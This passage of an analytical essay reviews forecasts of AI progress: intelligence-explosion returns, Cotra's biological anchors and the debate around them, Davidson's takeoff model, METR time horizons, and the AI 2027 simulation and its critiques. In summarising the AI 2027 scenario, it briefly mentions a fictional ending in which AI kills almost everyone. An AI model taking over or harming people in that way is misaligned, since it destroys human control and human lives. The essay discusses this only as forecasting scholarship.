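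Time horizons come last because capability was the tighter constraint in only a fifth of draws. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Using this figure instead of 131 days would raise the capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1. The efficiency returns would still be 1.07, so the conclusion would not change.

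This is a good argument for building a model even when its forecast is close to a coin toss. Someone arguing in prose could say that better data on efficiency, time horizons, task lengths and staff numbers would all be useful. Without a calculation, it would be hard to guess that the efficiency data would be more useful than the rest combined, or that we would learn almost nothing about this question from the trend in time horizons.

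The ranking could also guide policy. In the model, a limit that kept efficiency returns at or below 1 would prevent an explosion however fast capability improved. This would mean lowering those returns by about 6 per cent at the central estimate and by 60 per cent at the top of the 95 per cent interval. A government would therefore need to know the efficiency rate to determine how strict the limit had to be.

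AI companies hold most of the relevant data. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson argue for publishing it. Cunningham and colleagues, using a different model, also list efficiency growth inside companies among the biggest unknowns. Some data have started to appear, including a curve in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that shows how Anthropic's models, measured before their later training, have improved at predicting text. Calculating efficiency from such a curve also requires knowing how much computing power was used for each model, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of this have typically been too high. If those errors have grown over time, efficiency has improved faster than outsiders thought.

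The simulation probably understates the uncertainty about efficiency. The lowest of its four estimates is 0.09 a year, because it counts only improvements that help equally in small and large training runs. Using that estimate alone, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1. But the simulation almost never drew a rate that low, because Tadepalli averaged the margins of error within the four sources and left out the disagreement between them. Including that disagreement would strengthen the case for better measurement.

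### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes, perhaps too generously, that each doubling of A shrinks the human-only share by the same factor forever. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with work that is hard to check, such as new model designs. The last tenth of research tasks could therefore be much harder to automate than the first nine-tenths. The capability returns would have to fall about 70 per cent from their central value to drop below 1.

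Dividing one growth rate by another also works only if progress is steady, and it has not been. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. When progress is accelerating, the ratio understates the true returns if the modeller has counted all the research input. But staff numbers leave out the work that AI does, which makes the returns look too high. This omission is becoming serious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Most of Tadepalli's data are older than this, but an update would have to include AI labour.

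The evidence for a Pareto distribution is thin. METR's people completed 96 of the tasks that Tadepalli used, but only 15 of those took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. In a true Pareto distribution, k would be the same wherever the fit began, but here it rises from 0.52 for tasks over one hour to 0.73 for those over two and 1.31 for those over four. This may be partly because the test has few very long tasks, whereas real research includes projects that take months. If long projects make up more of the work than the fit implies, the true k is lower. The capability condition fails if k is below about 0.38, meaning that each doubling of the time horizon automates less than 23 per cent of the remaining work. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks, so the model already has to extrapolate beyond the longest task in the fit.

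A task's length is also a doubtful measure of its difficulty. An outstanding researcher might choose the right experiment in ten minutes, while a first-year student might not manage it in a month. In the model, this would count as a ten-minute task that AI mastered years ago. The model also still treats quantity as a substitute for quality within a task, so enough mediocre attempts at choosing a research direction equal one excellent attempt. Tadepalli acknowledges this and finds the assumption easier to accept for single tasks than for research as a whole.

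A more direct approach is to record which work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does this for one company, using 378 categories of research work weighted by staff time, but gives only totals. The share that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in the five months that Chan and colleagues cite. The remaining share therefore shrank at a continuous rate of about 0.7 a year, whereas k and the growth of time horizons imply a rate of 2.5 a year. Putting the lower rate into the formula would reduce the capability returns to just under 1. This check is crude, because five months at one company is a small sample, AI may be able to do work that staff still supervise closely, and the Pareto distribution describes only the longest tasks. Still, it suggests that capability may be a tighter constraint than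 the simulation implies.

The assumption that AI never fully automates research has a fairly small effect on the result. Full automation would remove the capability condition and leave only the efficiency condition, which 56 per cent of draws in the simulation met, compared with 49 per cent that met both. However, the model treats AI's ability to do a task better than any person only as a gain in efficiency. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which the AI Futures Project considers important.

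The largest omission is computing power for experiments, since the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill's baseline adjustment for this would raise the threshold from 1 to 3, and fewer than one in forty of the simulated efficiency returns were that high. The ranking of uncertainties also covers only the model's inputs. If those included experiments, learning how well AI labour can replace them might be worth as much as learning the efficiency rate.

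Training runs could impose a limit too. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms achieve nothing until the company can train on more chips. If real algorithms were like this, the lowest of the four efficiency estimates would be the right one for a software intelligence explosion, and there would be no explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs precisely because companies kept building larger ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms of other kinds, and past data cannot show how many they would find.

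## Forecasting AI's arrival from computing power

Models of an intelligence explosion start with AI that already does much of the research, so forecasters must separately estimate when such AI will arrive. The best-known attempt of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long draft report written at Open Philanthropy. Cotra divided the problem into two questions: how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when some project could afford that much.

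She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

### Six biological anchors

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked to biology, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. She considered several ways of estimating how much computation it had used, which she called anchors.

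The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra assumed that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and that a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. The brain's total computation over that time is

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

This is only about ten times what it took to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra thought a computer would need more computation than a brain. GPT-3 had already been trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and manufactured things tend to cost at least 1,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts. "Somewhat arbitrarily", she multiplied the estimate by 1,000, which gave 10^27. She then ruled out most of the low end of the range, because AI companies could easily have paid for such small training runs and would have if those runs produced transformative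 AI. That raised the median to about 10^28.

The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems throughout their history, rather than by one person's brain over a lifetime. Cotra supposed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that each did as much computation as a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP per second) for 10^16 seconds. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP.

The other four anchors start from a model that runs on about 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times Cotra's figure for the brain. The cost of training it is

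FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of seconds per example is called the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A second or so may be enough for predicting the next word, but a model learning to pick up complex new skills might need months or years. Cotra considered this her largest source of uncertainty, so she used three versions, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. The genome anchor also uses long horizons, but its model needs far fewer examples because it has only about 750 million adjustable numbers, one for each byte of the human genome, instead of roughly 300 trillion.

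| Anchor | Median training computation, with 2020 methods | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5 per cent |
| Brain-like network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20 per cent |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10 per cent |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30 per cent |
| Brain-like network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15 per cent |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10 per cent |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10 per cent |

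The last row is small because Cotra thought engineers could improve on evolution. Training AlphaStar took less computation than animals' nervous systems perform in one second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish.

### From computation to a date

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Epoch AI summarised them in a 2022 guide to the report:

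- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2 to 3 years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run rises steeply until 2025. It then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest country.

The result was a probability of about 8 per cent that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

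A rough calculation shows how the three trends lead to a date close to Cotra's median. After 2025 they together multiply effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, by about 2.5 a year. GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP is about 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. At 2.5-fold a year from 2020, closing that gap would take 29 years, until 2049. This calculation ignores the early surge in spending, the later limits and the other five anchors.

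In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux". She had spent most of her time on the biological side, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes that she gave relatively little to prices, algorithms and spending. But those three determine how fast the gap closes, and an error in a growth rate compounds every year.

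### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which he wrote as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. The first is with Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed, and bring human-level AI, around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008 without bringing human-level AI.

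In Yudkowsky's view, the timing of AI's arrival depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. The computation a brain uses is a single data point about how much evolution needed, and evolution worked very differently from an engineer.

A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips clearly use energy in quite different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they will also use computation in quite different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know so little about how either uses it. Averaging several such comparisons doesn't help if all of them are irrelevant.

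Cotra could answer that her model allows for better methods by including a rate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky tested that rate against history. If algorithmic progress had been halving the computation needed every 2 to 3 years, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers should then have been able to reproduce any 2021 AI system with 2006 techniques and about 50 times the computation. They should also have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. Yudkowsky found this very hard to believe, because the 2006 techniques predate most of deep learning.

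This was a thought experiment, so it didn't produce a better estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. But that rate was a good input to question, because it turned out to be the one Cotra got most wrong.

The energy analogy is less convincing. It does show that matching resources doesn't guarantee matching intelligence. But by 2021 there was evidence that neural networks improve predictably when developers train them with more computation, and nobody had found a similar relationship for the watts supplied to a computer. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect more computation to bring progress while doubting that any particular anchor gave the amount needed for transformative AI.

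### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky accepted much of this criticism. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI the way the report describes, by brute-force trial and error on very long tasks. He also agreed that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. He disagreed with readers who compared the framework to a climate model, because climate models try to include every major factor and Cotra's framework left out several that were almost certain to matter.

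Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) defended Cotra's report as a way to set a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI. If a brute-force method would work and a company could afford it by some year, somebody would probably have built transformative AI by then, using that method or a cheaper one. A new kind of AI would make the date earlier, so Yudkowsky's point that better methods will appear does not undermine the bound. Karnofsky quoted passages in which Cotra had made a similar argument.

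From the report and some informal judgement, Karnofsky derived these probabilities:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10 per cent | 10 to 50 per cent |
| 2060 | 50 per cent | 25 to 75 per cent |
| 2100 | about 67 per cent | 33 to 90 per cent |

Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of an upper bound, which holds only if the brute-force method can work at all. He thought it probably could not, and suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would stop bringing improvements not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design was a strong candidate, and so far he looks closer to right. Alexander's 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that improvement with scale has mostly continued and that no new paradigm has replaced neural networks. Today's models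 also use methods that GPT-3 lacked, such as reasoning at length before answering, so their success does not fully test Yudkowsky's claim about the older design.

The argument from affordability supports the view that transformative AI will probably arrive by 2060 or 2100, but it cannot show that arrival by 2036 is unlikely. Karnofsky had other reasons for doubting that the probability of arrival by 2036 was above 50 per cent. For example, fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right training data, and training on long tasks might still be unaffordable. These reasons were mostly verbal, and readers could easily have thought they came from the model.

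Cotra treated her results as a central estimate. She agreed that unknown methods needing less computing power made the dates too late, but thought that obstacles outside the model, such as a lack of data or the need for safety testing, roughly balanced this. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years and underestimate it in the distant future. The model includes neither the unknown methods nor the obstacles, so reading 2050 as a best guess rather than a limit was also a verbal judgement.

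### Davidson's feedback loops

Cotra's three trends continue at rates the forecaster chooses, however capable AI becomes. Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff makes these trends depend on AI's capabilities. It still relates capability to effective computation, but AI automates work gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computation. Partial automation raises economic output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which increases effective computation and allows more automation. Spending on AI also rises much faster after an investment "wake-up", when AI can do a noticeable share of the economy's work and investors see its value.

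According to Astral Codex Ten, these additions moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that, oddly, making full automation harder in the model can bring the wake-up earlier. The user enters the computation needed to automate every task and, separately, how many times less would be enough for a fifth of them. Suppose full automation needs 10^36 FLOP and a fifth of tasks needs 10,000 times less, or 10^32. A user who decides that the last tasks are much harder than the first might widen this gap to a factor of a million. Full automation stays at 10^36, so a fifth of tasks now needs only 10^30. If effective computation grows tenfold a year, AI reaches that level two years earlier, and the investors wake up earlier too.

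The user could instead have left the requirement for the first fifth of tasks at 10^32 and raised the requirement for full automation to 10^38. That would have made the gap just as wide without moving the wake-up. Both changes fit the claim that the last tasks are much harder than the first. If the user meant only that full automation needs more computing power, the earlier wake-up is an artefact of how the model takes its inputs.

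Even so, the result contains a useful idea, which is that if AI becomes profitable long before it can do everything, its earnings can pay for the remaining research. A long period of partial automation might therefore bring full automation sooner than an abrupt transition would, much as gradual progress led to AGI earlier in Martin's model. People who argue in prose that the last tasks will be very hard usually conclude only that full automation will come later, and they could easily overlook the money that automating the easier tasks would bring in first.

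The strength of this effect depends on how investors behave, which is a guess in the model. They may invest before AI automates a set share of tasks, because they expect that it will. Spending since 2020 does not settle how they behave, since Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson both predicted it fairly closely, although Cotra's model had no wake-up.

### The inputs compared with what happened

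Alexander's assessment draws on a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson were roughly right about both spending and falling prices. They left out the growing length of training runs, which added somewhat to the computation used. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the measured figure was 3.0. Effective computation therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected.

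The next table repeats the earlier calculation, from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor, with different growth rates.

| Annual growth in effective computation | Where the figure comes from | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 | 29 | 2049 |
| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson | 21 | 2041 |
| 8.3-fold | the same, with algorithms corrected to 3.0 | 12 | 2032 |
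| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's measurements | 11 | 2031 |

Correcting the input for algorithmic progress alone removes most of the difference. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's full model, its AGI forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Correcting the inputs changed the forecast by more than Davidson's feedback loops had.

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes about 18 years to close at 2.5-fold growth a year but only 7 at 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of a million shifts the date by only about six years, which weakens Yudkowsky's objection in one respect. But this holds only while growth continues at that pace. Epoch AI's figure includes a 3.6-fold annual increase in the computation itself, which would compound to more than a millionfold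 over 11 years, and companies would have to find the money and electricity for it.

Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, starting with how she used her main source. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The amount had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3 years, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow image test but not for a transformative task. Her reasoning was plausible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Without the adjustment, she would have estimated that efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year, still well below 3.0. Alexander attributes the rest of the gap to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on harder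 tasks, where more remains to be discovered.

This weakness was visible at the time. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted that admission and pointed out that the estimate relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also expected faster algorithmic progress. The model spread probability over more than 20 orders of magnitude of required computation, but it used fixed rates of improvement in prices and algorithms to convert computation into dates. Hobbhahn argued that these fixed rates made it overconfident. Partly for this reason, the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

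Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, and Ho later guessed tenfold. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders had typically overestimated the computation used in training and so underestimated algorithmic progress. Effective computation is the product of physical computation and algorithmic efficiency, so correcting both errors may hardly change a forecast date, but it does change what a forecaster should expect if the supply of chips stops growing.

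A rough test of the anchors is to use these figures to estimate how much computation a model trained in 2026 with 10^26 FLOP would have needed with the methods of 2020.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Equivalent with 2020 methods | Anchors whose medians it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 × 10^28 FLOP | lifetime |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10^30 | lifetime |
| 10-fold | 10^32 | lifetime and short horizon |

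On any of these estimates, AI has passed the median of the lifetime anchor without yet changing society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is only moderate evidence against that anchor, because its range extends far above the median and society may take years to make full use of a new model. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same doubt begins to apply to the short-horizon anchor. But the efficiency estimates come from benchmarks, and Cotra had worried that progress on benchmarks would overstate progress towards transformative AI. If she was right, the equivalents in the table are too high and the test is weaker evidence about the anchors.

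## AI 2027 and the extrapolation of task length

In 2020, no measure of AI's abilities seemed good enough to extrapolate towards transformative AI, so Cotra compared AI with brains and evolution. In March 2025, METR published a new candidate measure, the length of task that an AI can complete. The AI Futures Project regards this measure as better evidence than comparisons with the brain, and its forecasts for *AI 2027* drew heavily on it.

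### How METR measures task length

METR assembles software and research tasks, mostly ones that a program can score, and has skilled people attempt them. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks. They fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

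Here t is the length of the task and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals H the chance of success is 50 per cent, so H is the model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in METR's first report, had a horizon of about an hour. METR also works out the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is typically about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon. For Sonnet it was 15 minutes. An hour's horizon means that a person would need an hour for the task, not that the AI works alone for an hour. The AI is usually faster.

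From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth a year. At the older pace, Sonnet's one-hour horizon would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026 instead of up to 27, although METR measured the 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already found tenfold growth. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of the computing budget that companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning as quickly. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

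The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But an error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if METR had used more skilled people for the longer tasks, as Kokotajlo suspects. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

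Long tasks are also expensive to build, as is timing people on them. According to a progress report by METR (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that as models approached that limit, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, the horizon would take more than a year to grow from 5.3 to 66 hours.

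The tasks also cover only part of AI research. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on these. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Separately, Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers.

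### A scenario with a simulation behind it

*AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Its AI takes over coding in March 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story then splits into an ending in which AI kills almost everyone and one in which people keep control. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

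Five research supplements accompanied the story. The one on timing, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI that does all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power.

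Their simpler method, called time-horizon extension, starts from Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. Each forecaster guesses what horizon a superhuman coder would need and how fast horizons will double. The simulation then adds a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, subtracts a little because companies have better models than they release, and shortens the wait because AI speeds up research. It runs many times, drawing inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges.

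Lifland preferred a more complex method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems with automatic scoring. The forecasters then estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separate such an AI from a superhuman coder. They list seven gaps, including handling large codebases, working without automatic feedback and "other". Lifland's central estimates add up to about 43 months, Jurkovic's to 33, and those of professional forecasters at FutureSearch to 75. One of the largest disagreements was over working without feedback, which they put at 6, 3 and 18 months respectively. METR's later results on judgement tasks suggest that this gap was worth listing separately, since a trend in tasks with checkable answers would not reflect it.

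| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After adjusting for factors outside the models | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### Fifty months, whatever the starting point

Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance, and Jurkovic 40 per cent, that the doubling time would shrink even without help from AI. In that case, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 5 months. The next two take 4.5 and 4.05 months, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

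5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

This is singular growth, and the starting horizon does not appear in the sum. The table shows that the starting horizon matters little when the target is 10 years of human work, Lifland's central guess for a superhuman coder.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 5 months | Time if each doubling is 10 per cent shorter |
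|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 81 months | 41 months |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 111 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 260 months | 49.8 months |

If doubling times were constant, an AI that could only do tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds would be 15 years further from the target than one that could do 15-minute tasks. Under the 10 per cent rule, the gap would be less than nine months.

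A computational physicist who blogs as titotal centred a long critique on this in June 2025. The model's central doubling time was 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The formula gives a complex number for 2030. A Reddit user had run the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got 2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder.

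The 10 per cent rule also hid how much the forecasters disagreed. Jurkovic's target was about six weeks of work, and Lifland's was 79 times as long. Their dates are less than 8 months apart under the rule, but would be 28 months apart if every doubling took 4.5 months.

A modeller could accept all this if there were good evidence for the rule, but Lifland and Jurkovic had little. They noted that horizons had grown faster since 2024, and that for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. Under the 10 per cent rule, a doubling from one month takes about 63 per cent as long as a doubling from one day. titotal doubted that the later steps would be smaller for language models, which can learn from many worked examples of short tasks but few of long ones. The recent speed-up was evidence for faster growth but not for this formula. To illustrate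 this, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The original simulation drew many inputs at random to reflect uncertainty, but it kept the 10 per cent fixed.

Lifland replied that the case for shrinking doubling times is stronger for long tasks than for short ones, so anyone who starts from nanoseconds should give the rule a much lower probability. This is reasonable, and in a May 2025 revision Lifland made the probability rise with the horizon and let the 10 per cent vary. But a lower starting horizon then delays the forecast mainly through the forecaster's judgement of how probable the rule is, and the measured horizon still has little effect once the rule applies.

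### Where the text and the code disagreed

titotal also compared the published explanation with the program. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best people in 2026. The simulation did not use the result. Each forecaster supplied a separate range of dates, and Lifland's stretched to 2031. The write-up did list these ranges, but a reader could easily think that the simulation started from the fitted curve. The fit itself depended on a guess that scores would level off around 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, it came out close to the scores AI had already achieved. Lifland answered that such a ceiling makes no sense when known solutions score higher, and that forecasters should adjust a fit when they know something it leaves out.

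A graph that the team shared widely did not come from the simulation either. Its caption described doubling times that shrank by 15 per cent instead of 10, and the graph left out METR's two earliest data points. Commentators had compared new models with this curve to judge whether the forecast was on track. Lifland agreed that the curve did not represent typical runs of the simulation.

The most consequential problem concerned how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The simulation starts with a small speed-up, for example 1.1 times, and ends with a large one, for example 8.5 times. Its authors meant to interpolate the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, this gives

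1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code interpolated the whole number instead:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had brought the median date forward by about nine months. titotal had noticed a symptom of the bug by running the formula backwards. The formula implied that research in 2022 had gone at only 0.6 times its normal speed, as if not having AI tools made researchers slower than normal. The intended formula avoids this because the part of the speed multiplier above 1 shrinks towards zero in the past and never becomes negative.

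Even without the bug, horizons grew super-exponentially in the model's "exponential" case, because Lifland and Jurkovic deliberately included AI's help with research, which shortened doubling times that were otherwise constant. Lifland agreed that the write-up should have explained this.

### The case for an imperfect model

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to correct the explanation. They defended the decision to publish, arguing that forecasts of advanced AI are too important not to attempt and that anyone who wants to include every important factor has to guess some of the numbers. A published model lets other people see and challenge the guesses. They called theirs the "least bad" forecast available and invited critics to build a better one.

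titotal objected that adding factors makes a model worse if nobody knows how they interact. METR's data then consisted of 11 models, and the full simulation had at least nine parameters. One reader of the exchange added that if small changes to the parameters move the answer a lot, and the modellers choose whichever values feel right, they might as well draw the curve by hand. Another suggested that forecasters should report a range of medians when they have no reason to prefer one number to another.

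Transparency is a strong but limited defence of the model. titotal needed the public code to show that the starting horizon hardly mattered, and a forecaster who had simply named 2027 would have given critics no code to test. But transparency helps only readers who examine the model, and the team did not state prominently that the forecast relied on intuition until December 2025, eight months after publication. Being the least bad model is also a weak reason to trust its dates, since every available model could be poor. In that case it might be better to widen the forecast, as Lifland did when he moved his own median to 2030.

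It is also unclear how much the story depended on the simulation. Kokotajlo recalls that the team wrote both in parallel for months. They first chose 2027 because it was his median, based on general arguments and a crude early version of benchmarks and gaps. More careful modelling then moved his median to 2028. Rewriting the story would have taken a long time, so they kept 2027, which he still considered the most likely single year. The simulation was therefore partly a check on a date the team had already chosen, though Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten the story if the simulation had made 2027 look implausible.

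### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model still extends METR's trend, but in terms of effective computation instead of calendar time, so progress slows if the growth of computing power or staff slows. It has three stages, in which AI first takes over coding, then acquires "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers. The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, defined as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

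With Lifland's central inputs and shrinking doublings, the old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. The project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

- two years from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated;
- one year from slower growth in computing power and staff;
- one year from including computing power for experiments, which the old model left out;
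- one year from new estimates of other parameters, mostly about the growth of time horizons.

The first item came partly from correcting the interpolation and partly from accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The old model had assumed, without the team realising it, that if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software would permanently improve at twice the percentage rate. This amounts to setting β to zero in Jones's equation. The team said that improvements to the model changed its views more than all the evidence since April.

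The new model still depends heavily on whether doublings get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note, points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing only the one that controls how much easier or harder each doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's author suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle that parameter's value, and proposes an 8-parameter model that relies on more direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work. Kokotajlo found the same sensitivity with his own inputs. Assuming that every doubling takes the same time delayed his forecast date by five years, to 2034, but also using the faster doubling time of recent years gave 2030.

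### How the dates moved in 2026

The forecasters have published regular updates since then. The table gives their median dates for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. They cut their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would require, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change in doubling time came largely from data, but the change in the required horizon was a judgement about what the data mean, and someone less impressed by the same model could have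 left the requirement at three years.

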